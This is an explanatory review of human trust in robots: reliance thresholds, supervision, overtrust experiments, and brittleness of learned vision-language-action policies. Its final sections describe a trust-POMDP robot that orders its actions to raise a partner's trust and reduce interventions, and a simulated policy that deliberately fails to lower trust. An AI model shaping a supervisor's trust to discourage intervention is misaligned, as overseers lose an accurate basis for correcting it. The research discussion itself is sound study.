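# Trust, Handover of Control and Physical Safety When People Work with Learned Robots

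## Trust, reliance and control: the terms and the problem

Robots that work near people, from assembly-line arms to driverless taxis, increasingly run on software that engineers fit to recorded data instead of writing out rule by rule. The people around these robots have to judge when to let the machine carry on and when to step in. Psychologists and engineers studied that judgement long before such robots existed, mostly in cockpits, on ships and in chemical plants, and most of the vocabulary comes from their research. They could usually assume that the machine followed a procedure somebody had written down. That assumption fails for learned robots, which makes the judgement harder.

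### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the most common definition of trust in machines: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For a robot, this means a person's expectation that it will do a task well. Trust is a state of mind, so researchers have to measure it by questionnaire or infer it from behaviour. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the robot act, following its advice or not pressing the stop button. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually does the task.

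Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but not always. Lee and See point out that an operator can trust an automatic system and still not use it, because there isn't time to switch it on. People can also follow a robot they consider unreliable. *Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour lowered people's opinion of its reliability but had no effect on their willingness to do what it asked, even when the requests were odd. People in a staged fire evacuation likewise followed a robot that had already made mistakes. Questionnaires can also be misleading. In a 1993 study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the reverse of what one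 would expect.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a robot for a given task and how well the robot does that task. Overtrust is more trust than the robot's performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. For the corresponding behaviour, Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting it. Lee and See describe misuse by the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for a day or more, until the ship ran aground. They also describe disuse in some paper mills, where workers rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

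Lee and See add that trust should be specific, which matters a good deal for robots. Someone with high functional specificity trusts the robot's grip on boxes but doubts its grip on bottles, while someone with low functional specificity has one opinion of the whole machine. Temporal specificity means that trust also changes when conditions do, for example when the light fades or somebody rearranges the room.

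### When to let the robot act

How good does a robot have to be before leaving it alone makes sense? Take doing the task oneself as the zero point. If the robot succeeds, the person gains G, which is often just the time saved. If it fails, the person loses L. With p as the chance of success, letting the robot act is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so it beats doing the job by hand when

pG > (1 − p)L.

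Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and so

p > L/(G + L).

Suppose a household robot saves its owner five minutes when it loads the dishwasher successfully. When it breaks a glass, sweeping up and buying another takes 45 minutes. The threshold success rate, above which the robot saves time on average, is 45/(5 + 45), or 90%. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time saves an average of two and a half minutes per load, and one that succeeds 85% of the time loses the same amount. With plastic cups, a failure might mean only five minutes of picking up, which lowers the threshold to 50%. If breaking an heirloom bowl would be as bad for the owner as losing 495 minutes, the threshold rises to 99%. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time with all three should therefore load the cups and ordinary glasses but not the bowl.

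*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) already used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults. Experimenters also assign such values to outcomes in their tasks. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that picked goods off supermarket shelves. A successful pick earned 3 points, a failed one lost 4, and stepping in beforehand scored 0. To maximize their expected score, supervisors should have let the robot try whenever its chance of success was above 4/7, about 57%.

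The rule also shows where overtrust can come from. In a definition by Wagner and colleagues that Aroyo and colleagues quote, a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the loss, the chance of a mistake, or both. In the terms above, that is an error in L, in p, or in both. The two errors have different remedies. Watching the robot for a week may correct a bad estimate of p but teach the owner nothing about L. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds a cause that comes before any estimate: people sometimes don't notice that they can choose between using the machine and doing the task by hand.

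People can also rely on a robot the right share of the time but on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability of taking the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They distinguish losses caused by relying too often or too seldom from losses caused by relying on the wrong occasions. Suppose the dishwasher robot succeeds with 98% of plate loads and 70% of glass loads, and the two kinds are equally common. The best plan is to give it only the plates, which are half of all loads. Averaged over all loads, this gains two minutes per load. An owner who hands over half the loads at random has the same reliance level but loses a minute and a half per load.

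Guo and colleagues also object to calling reliance appropriate whenever the machine turns out to be right. Relying on a machine can be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong, because reliance should be judged by what the person could have known at the time.

The rule has limits when a robot can injure someone. It averages over outcomes and assumes that whoever collects G also bears L, which is false if the robot saves an employer money and breaks a worker's wrist. A large L also pushes the threshold so close to 100% that nobody can check whether the robot meets it just by watching. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand runs, an observer needs to see about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure, and future runs must resemble those already seen.

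### What a learned component changes

A policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. On a traditional factory arm, the policy is a program that lists steps such as moving to a point and closing the gripper. A learned policy is a large set of numerical parameters that engineers adjust until its outputs match recorded examples, often made by people steering the robot through the task. The most ambitious kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that must take both images and a natural-language instruction as input and that directly generates control commands. *MANGO* (2026) describes a process in which the model receives camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state at each step, and outputs a short sequence of movements, which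 an ordinary controller converts into joint motion. Google's RT-1, which Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe as the first VLA to cover a broad range of robotic tasks, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a model already trained on images and text from the internet, and most later VLAs copy that design.

Nobody can read such a policy to find out when it will fail. The best clue is how much a situation differs from the training data, which people judge poorly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs that did well on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, by changing one thing at a time. One widely used model, π0, succeeded 94.2% of the time in the original scenes. Moving the camera, which a person watching would hardly consider a change, cut this to 15.8%. Success fell to 6.6% when the arm started from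 a different pose, but only to 79.6% when the lighting changed.

The results on instructions are more troubling for anyone who hopes to correct a robot by talking to it. Fei and colleagues changed the request from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, with both in the scene, and made similar swaps in other tasks. Success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original target. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with the original one, apparently because it had learned what usually happens in the scene.

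These were simulations of models from 2024 and 2025, and some of the weaknesses have since shrunk. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 69.7% for its own model over the same seven kinds of change. It also reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, drops only 0.8 points under altered lighting. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces most of the visual brittleness to the part of the model that handles spatial relations, and finds that a small one-off adjustment recovers much of the loss. However, someone still has to notice that the camera has moved before making that adjustment.

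Tests on real robots support the same conclusion. In *One View, One Action* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of trials under new camera views and 30.0% from shifted starting poses, and the paper's own method raised these rates to 60.0% and 56.7%. The figures are rough because there were only five trials per task and setting. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), success varied widely by task. From a camera position absent from training, the paper's improved policy succeeded in all 30 attempts with a laptop lid but only 14 of 30 with a headphone stand. An owner who had watched the laptop task would have had no reason to expect so many failures with the headphone stand.

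Retraining a robot's model replaces its parameters, and the updated version can be better on average but worse in one particular kitchen. Results from Fei and colleagues show how this could happen. They tested OpenVLA-OFT and a variant trained on all four of LIBERO's task groups. In the original scenes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% and the variant 97.6%. With altered backgrounds, OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.4% and the variant 83.6%, while with altered lighting the variant did better, 91.6% against 85.8%. Neither model replaced the other in a home, but an owner who received the variant as an update would have seen a slightly higher headline score and a robot that coped less well with a new tablecloth. Months of experience with the old version would have done little to help the owner predict that.

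### The person left to watch

The usual answer to an unreliable machine is to put a person in charge of it. Call that person the supervisor: someone who watches one or more robots and intervenes when needed, by stopping, correcting or replacing what the robot does. In the dishwasher example, suppose the owner catches a share c of the robot's failures in time and finishes those loads by hand. Only uncaught failures then cost L, and the threshold falls to (1 − c)L/(G + (1 − c)L). If the owner catches four failures in five, a robot with ordinary glasses needs to succeed only 64% of the time instead of 90%. On paper, supervision makes a mediocre robot worth having. (Watching takes time too, of course, and an owner who stands over the machine for the full five minutes has saved nothing.)

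Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt that c will be high. Writing mainly about chemical plants and flight decks, she argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. Taking over in those situations needs skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has only watched for months is therefore out of practice just when the process needs better control than usual. An operator who must act at once also has no time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

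Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that operators cannot check the controller's decisions as it makes them, because the plant uses it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

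Bainbridge's paper is short and relies more on argument than measurement, so it can't be used to estimate how large any of these effects will be for a given robot. She also noted that the problem is milder when frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so operators may need more training as automation becomes more reliable. The checking problem she described is worse with learned policies, because they lack the rules that a supervisor could compare her controllers' behaviour with.

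### Four questions

What the supervisor can achieve depends on how the designers arrange the handover of control, which is the transfer of authority over the robot's actions from machine to person or from person to machine. Four questions help distinguish one arrangement from another.

1. Who notices the failure? It may be the robot, a supervisor, a bystander or nobody. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

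2. Who has authority? The person who sees the problem may not be the one who can stop the robot, and the robot may be able to refuse or delay a command.

3. How much time is there? Bainbridge thought manual shutdown workable where a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds she called for a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not provide one and the cost of failure was unacceptable, she said not to build the process.

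4. What happens if nobody answers? Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge's advice was to shut down automatically. That suits an arm bolted to a bench. A car in fast traffic can be in more danger stationary than moving, and a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls on whatever is next to it.

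## An evacuation robot that people followed despite its errors

The best-known evidence that people overtrust robots comes from the staged fire evacuation mentioned above. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a smoke-filled building minutes after watching it lose its way, and the researchers expected them to refuse.

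### The experiment

Each participant met a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and followed it to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The robot took a direct route for 13 participants and performed badly for another 13. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a bad run in which the robot entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one. Participants then shut the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, without having warned them of an emergency, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

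When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway with exit signs over it. All 26 participants followed the robot.

All 13 people followed the robot after a bad run. This is a small sample, but if only 79% of people would follow such a robot, the chance of all 13 doing so would be under 5%. The experiment can't show how much the bad run mattered, because it may have lowered people's opinion of the robot without stopping anyone from following it.

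The team then tested 16 more people in harsher versions of the experiment. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way and no visible exit. Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* list five people with an immobilized robot and six with the dark room, which leaves five for a "broken robot" condition. Gizmodo Australia reports that most of the six did not go back the way they had come and that two squeezed past the furniture.

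Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. The first 26 all followed, so the five who didn't must have been among the 16 people in the harsher versions, about a third of them. The groups in those versions are too small to compare with one another. A later paper by three of the researchers counts one more person as following or waiting.

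### Why they followed

The same researchers had found the opposite in simulations. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes online experiments in which people went through a maze with a robot guide and then chose whether to use it again in a second maze. Self-reported trust was 53% lower after a bad first round than after a good one, and people tended not to follow the robot again. In a simulated version of the office evacuation, far fewer people followed the robot after it had got lost on the way to a meeting. These results fitted the researchers' theory, which multiplies the loss from a failure by the chance that the robot will fail. Under this theory, someone who has just watched the robot get lost should think failure more likely and refuse to follow it, but people in the real corridor still followed it.

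The most direct explanation is that participants overtrusted the robot. Most said they had noticed its earlier mistake, and 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. They answered afterwards, though, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred their trust from having just followed the robot.

Many participants probably doubted that there was a fire. Wagner's slides report low scores for realism, and some people dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Under the rule in the previous section, L is close to zero for a person who thinks the fire is fake, so following the robot makes sense even if p is low. However, Wagner and colleagues say that people followed the robot whether or not they found the situation realistic. Ethical rules forbid putting anyone in real danger, so laboratory work can't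 fully settle whether doubts about the fire explain why people followed. A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people, and 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. This result makes the high rate of following more credible but doesn't explain why people followed.

Participants may also have thought that following was their job. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers had told them that the study was testing the robot's ability to guide people. They may have followed the robot out of politeness to the experimenter, or to see the test through. The researchers themselves suggested that the robot had become an authority figure.

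People comply with robots even when there is no experimenter to please. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by, who didn't know they were in an experiment, to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. It would be odd to call that trust, so the fact that people follow a robot down a corridor is weak evidence of what they think of it.

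The best explanation for the details is that the robot was the most conspicuous source of new information and its suggestion was fairly sensible. The smoke was in the hallway that participants had come through, and the robot pointed somewhere else. Few of them noticed the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues add that people in emergencies tend to become passive and may fix on the most obvious route, in which case the participants never compared the exits. Getting lost on the way to a conference room is also weak evidence that a robot labelled as an emergency guide has wrong information about a fire. In Lee and See's terms, a person with high functional specificity could doubt the robot's navigation and still trust its information about the fire.

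Other results from the same group also suggest that people are influenced more by what they see and hear at the moment of decision than by what they remember. In the physical experiment, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. In the simulated evacuations, apologies and promises worked much better when the robot made them as it asked people to follow than when it made them right after its mistake. According to Wagner's slides, about 23% of people trusted the robot with the early message and 70% with the late one.

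Every condition used the robot, so a comparison with an illuminated arrow on a stand would have been useful. If people had followed the arrow just as readily, the result would reflect how people respond to signs in emergencies more than how they respond to robots. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people relied on the robot, but much weaker evidence that they trusted it.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

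Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to make a judgement they could make unaided, then had a robot give them worthless advice. Participants took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight grey images of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then the participant chose whether to fire a missile.

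The robot told participants that it could be wrong and stressed that the decision was theirs. In fact, it agreed or disagreed with them at random, each half the time. Participants got no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right.

The 135 people in the first experiment got 72.1% of their first answers right. When the robot disagreed, they switched to its answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy fell to 53.8%, not much better than chance. In 61.9% of cases, they also reversed the decision implied by their first answer about whether to kill.

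These figures allow a rough estimate of which answers people gave up. Let a be the share of correct first answers that they abandoned and b the share of wrong ones, and assume that 72.1% of first answers were also correct in the rounds where the robot disagreed. The switches then add up to

0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583.

The correct final answers consist of right answers that people kept and wrong answers that they switched, so

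0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538.

Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.72. People had some sense of when they had been wrong, but the robot still led them to abandon more than half of their right answers. Their reliance level, as Guo and colleagues define it, was 58.3%, whereas the best level for a robot that guesses is zero.

Judged by the robot's performance, this was plainly overtrust, but it was more reasonable given what participants knew. When a person and a robot make independent errors on a question with two equally likely answers, the best policy is to go with whichever is right more often. Participants felt unsure of themselves. Their confidence averaged 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, with those who later switched starting at 49 and those who did not at 66. Someone who feels close to guessing, and who assumes that a machine built to process images does better, should switch.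 That assumption was wrong, but participants had no way to learn this from the task.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that people believed it was competent and weren't just conforming. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had switched often may have inferred from their own switching that the robot was intelligent. The evacuees may likewise have inferred that they trusted their robot because they had followed it.

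Those participants had only just met their adviser, whereas the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) worked with an assistant for three months on command exercises. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. Saving all the soldiers would kill about 4 million civilians, while saving all the civilians would kill about 6 million soldiers.

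After each cadet gave a first answer, the assistant advised them in writing to minimize total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended up returning to their first answer.

The robot and the person look equally persuasive, at 48.8% and 47.6%, but with groups of this size the data are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. Because every cadet received advice, some of the changes may come from answering the same question three times. About half of the cadets did not change their answers at all after the first recommendation. Cadets explained their choices by citing trust in the assistant, but also outcomes, duties to protect people and their own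 values. A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study measures how much influence the robot had, but not whether it was too much.

### When nothing goes wrong for three weeks

Trust that comes from experience is easier to justify than trust in a stranger, but it can still go further than the evidence supports. In a video-based experiment, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine being on a four-week safari while a robot fed their beloved cat at home. Each day participants chose between a day safari, out of reach of a telephone, and a boring drive to another village, where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked well until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. The cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days.

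Trust rose quickly and the checks became less frequent. Ullrich and colleagues also varied whether people saw a demonstration of the robot's skill and whether they read reports by other users. Participants largely ignored this information or were affected by it only for a while, and their own experience mattered much more.

Checking less often is reasonable up to a point, because every good day is evidence that the robot works, but this evidence accumulates slowly. After 21 good days in a row, a participant could be 95% confident only that the robot would fail on fewer than about 13% of days, which still allows nearly one missed feeding a week. Anyone who drove to the village every third day would have been sure to catch the three-day fault while it lasted, and could have gone on safari the other two days.

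The cat was imaginary, and nobody had anything real to lose. Ullrich and colleagues also use the decision to rely on the robot as a proxy for trust, but they acknowledge that habit could lead to the same decision.

### Humanlike robots and their mistakes

A face or a friendly voice doesn't make a robot better at its job, so any trust these features add could lead people to rely on it more than they should. The added trust seems to be small. In the first drone experiment, 66 participants sat with a life-sized humanoid robot and 69 saw an animated version on a screen. People rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86), but Holbrook and colleagues found no difference in how often people deferred to the two versions. A second experiment compared virtual robots that varied in how humanlike they were, and people trusted the most humanlike modestly more than the least.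 With every version, participants reversed their judgement in most of the cases where the robot disagreed with them.

Physical presence had a larger effect in an earlier experiment that Holbrook and colleagues cite. People were more willing to throw books in the trash when the robot that suggested it was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. Other studies have not consistently found that physical robots are more persuasive.

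Humanlike behaviour may matter more once a robot makes a mistake. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, using Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with it (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*). Pepper was either animated or stationary. It made social errors such as interrupting people, reasoning illogically and drifting off topic, according to George Mason University. The researchers recorded how much participants said they trusted the robot and how far it influenced their decisions. They also tracked brain activity with near-infrared light and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva.

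In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, errors lowered reported trust in both versions of Pepper, but they reduced the robot's influence on what people did only when it was expressive. Frontal brain regions associated with social reasoning were also more active when the expressive robot erred. This suggests that people judged its errors somewhat as they would judge a rude colleague's.

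The hormone results are more tentative. High levels of oxytocin, which has a reputation for promoting bonding, were associated with low trust, most strongly when the animated robot made errors. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as vigilance about broken social norms. Further analyses, including one that balanced the order of the interactions, pointed in the same direction but gave only slight support for the pattern.

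Social behaviour can also help a robot regain trust after an error. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a robot that reacted to its own error with humanlike expressions and tone of voice as more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no error. This result may differ from Pepper's because the emotional reaction showed awareness of the mistake, whereas Pepper's mistakes were themselves bad manners.

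A strong reaction to errors isn't necessarily bad for calibrating trust, since people who have just heard illogical advice should be warier of the next piece. But they may generalize from the wrong behavior. For example, whether a robot interrupts people may say little about how well it lifts boxes.

Pepper's errors changed people's behaviour and the evacuation robot's apparently did not, possibly because the tasks differed. Pepper made its errors in the same kind of conversation in which it gave advice, with no alarm going off. The evacuation robot made its errors on an ordinary walk, and people then had to decide quickly whether to follow it when an alarm sounded.

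### From scripted robots to learned ones

None of these experiments tested how people respond to the errors of a learned policy. A hidden person steered the guide robot, the drone adviser's opinions were random, and the researchers decided in advance when the feeding robot would fail, what the cadets' assistant would recommend and which errors Pepper would make. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers have rarely studied how trust forms when the robot is fully autonomous. Their pilot study used a social robot with no hidden operator and no scripted recovery from mistakes.

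Researchers can only say that people trust a robot too much if they know how good the robot is. Scripting makes this easy, because the researchers designed the robot to guess. The success rate of a learned policy in a particular room has to be estimated, and the estimate is often poor.

The findings about people probably carry over to a learned robot that moves and points in the same way, since participants reacted to what the robot did and could not see what was controlling it. But a learned robot's errors are likely to be different. Most evacuees recognized that the robot was making a mistake when it drove in circles. The models in Fei and colleagues' tests, by contrast, tended to carry on towards the old target after a new instruction. Anyone who missed the instruction would think a robot doing this was working properly, so the error wouldn't lower their trust.

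Personal experience, which mattered most to Ullrich's participants, is also a less reliable guide to how a learned policy will behave. Three weeks of feeding the cat successfully are weak evidence of how the robot will behave after somebody moves the camera or the manufacturer updates the model.

Most people who work with robots also have more options than an evacuee, who can follow the robot or ignore it but cannot control it, as Wagner and colleagues point out. An operator can interrupt the robot and take over. Wagner and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which poor performance did reduce such operators' trust.

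## A table-clearing robot that estimates and changes its partner's trust

When operators can take over from a robot, each choice to intervene or hold back gives some evidence of how much they trust it. A robot could use these choices to estimate its partner's trust, then choose its own actions partly for their effect on that trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot arm that does this while clearing a table. They fitted only the robot's model of the person to data.

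They had seen clear undertrust in one of their studies. The arm could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break.

### The task

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot starts moving towards one object, and the person either lets it carry on or picks up the object instead. The team's points depend on the object and on what happens:

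| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes | Let the robot act if its success rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 3/4 |

The last column applies the threshold L/(G + L) from the first section, which gives 4/(2 + 4) for the can and 9/(3 + 9) for the glass. Dropping a bottle does no harm, so the person can let the robot try. If the robot succeeded 70% of the time with every object, the person should let it clear the bottles and the can but clear the glass themselves.

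### A hidden number from 1 to 7

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, the current state of the world and the robot's action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Earlier events have no separate effect, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past. "Partially observable" means that the robot cannot see part of the state. It assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part and revises these probabilities during the task. Solving the POMDP produces a policy for choosing actions based on these probabilities and the part of the state the robot can see.

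In Chen and colleagues' version, the trust-POMDP, the robot can see which objects are still on the table but not its partner's trust, which is represented as a whole number from 1 to 7. A person's reaction when the robot reaches for the glass could depend on everything the robot has done so far. Planning with that whole history would be unmanageable, so the model uses the trust number in its place.

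The robot then needs a model of how trust changes and how it affects what people do. To build one, the researchers recruited 231 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and got usable data from 222. Each person watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to intervene and saw the result. In one round the robot always succeeded, and in another it was likely to fail. Before the task and after every step, participants answered four questions from Muir's questionnaire, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. The trust score was the average of their answers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

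The model of how trust changes is linear with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation.

Each outcome, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the can, has its own α and β. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.8 and β is 1.4 after a success with a bottle. Trust of 3 then rises to 3.8 on average, while trust of 6 rises only to 6.2. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4 after a failure, trust of 6 drops to 4 and trust of 3 drops to 2.2. In the fitted model, too, people with high trust lost more of it when the robot failed and gained less when it succeeded. Trust stayed level or fell slightly when the person intervened.

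The model of what people do has two steps. Trust first determines how confident the person is that the robot will succeed with a particular object, and this confidence then determines the chance of letting it try:

confidence = S(γ × trust + η)

chance of letting the robot act = S(confidence × reward for success + (1 − confidence) × reward for failure).

S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0. Each object has its own γ and η. The expression inside the second S is the expected score from letting the robot act, so someone exactly at the threshold lets it proceed half the time. Above the threshold the chance rises gradually, which allows for people who hesitate or misjudge. The formula gives these chances of letting the robot act:

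| Object | 50% confident | 75% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 68% | 71% |
| Fish can | 27% | 62% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 5% | 50% | 86% |

In the bottle row, even a person who is certain that the robot will succeed lets it take a bottle only 73% of the time, because just one point is at stake. This is a weakness, since real people with nothing to lose would presumably intervene less than 27% of the time.

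The table also shows how the robot can infer trust from behaviour. Suppose the robot treats 50% and 90% confidence as equally likely. If the person lets it take the can, the probability that their confidence is 90% rises from 50% to 75%, because people with that much confidence allow this about three times as often. If the person lets it take a bottle, the probability rises only to 53%. Riskier objects are therefore better tests of trust, though a failed test has worse consequences.

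### Why it starts with the bottles

The trust-POMDP robot takes the bottles first and the glass last. People are unlikely to stop it from taking a bottle even if they distrust it, and each success raises their trust. With the invented numbers above, three bottles raise trust from 3 to about 5. If a person with trust of 3 thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with the glass, and a person with trust of 5 thinks it has an 85% chance, the chance that the person lets it try rises from 14% to 77%. For a robot that never drops the glass, this raises the expected reward from 0.4 points to 2.3. Waiting reduces the reward only slightly, because the planner discounts rewards by 1% per step, or about 4% for an object moved from first place to last.

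Chen and colleagues compared this robot with a "myopic" one whose model of people left out trust. The myopic robot went for the largest reward first, so it took the glass, then the can, then the bottles. In the online test, 101 people worked with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the myopic one, again through videos. Another 20 people worked with a real arm, ten in each group. Participants still answered the trust questionnaire, but the robot had no access to their answers.

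Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher in both tests. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real arm, though the second estimate is rough because each group had only ten people. Online, people also intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real arm, nobody intervened for the can, and the intervention rate for the glass was 71% lower. With ten people per group, that 71% must mean that seven people stopped the myopic robot and two stopped the trust-POMDP robot. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

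Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, which is surprising for a method that works by building trust. Chen and colleagues attribute this to early successes raising trust more than late ones. The myopic robot prompted more interventions, but people's trust jumped when they let it take the glass at the start. The trust-POMDP robot may have gained most of its advantage from timing, since it reached for the glass only after people had watched it clear everything else.

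The comparison doesn't show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A fixed rule to take the least risky object first would have produced much the same behavior, and the researchers did not test one. A model of the person should matter more when partners differ. For example, the robot could go straight to the glass with someone who already trusts it.

The arm also succeeded every time in both tests, so every intervention lost points and more trust was always better. The same clearing order could do harm if the planner overestimated the robot's skill. A robot that dropped half of all wine glasses would lose an average of three points per attempt, so raising the chance of an attempt from 14% to 77% would increase the expected loss from 0.4 points to 2.3. Success with plastic bottles is weak evidence that the robot can handle wine glasses, but the model has a single trust score for the whole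 robot, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that the robot's abilities stay the same. A learned grasping policy could get worse after an update or a change in the room, and the planner would keep building trust that the robot no longer deserved.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then used their fitted model to simulate a robot that drops the wine glass 90% of the time and whose planner accounts for this failure rate. Letting this robot try to clear the glass scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should always intervene. The planner's first solution was to reach for the glass immediately, when people are most likely to stop the robot.

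The researchers next let the planner fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now started with the can to test the person's trust. If the person stopped it, the robot inferred that trust was already low and had no need to fail on purpose. If the person let it proceed, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles. By the time it reached for the glass, trust had fallen far enough that the person would probably step in.

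Because the new scoring gives a lower reward for bottles, giving up three successful ones loses 0.9 points instead of the original 3. To break even, the tactic must therefore make an attempt at the glass about 12 percentage points less likely under the new scoring, compared with 38 under the original.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, while a policy that maximized trust instead of points scored −1.65. The trust-maximizing policy also began with the glass, partly because a failure reduces trust less when trust is still low. The difference in scores supports the researchers' conclusion that a robot that sometimes fails should not simply maximize trust.

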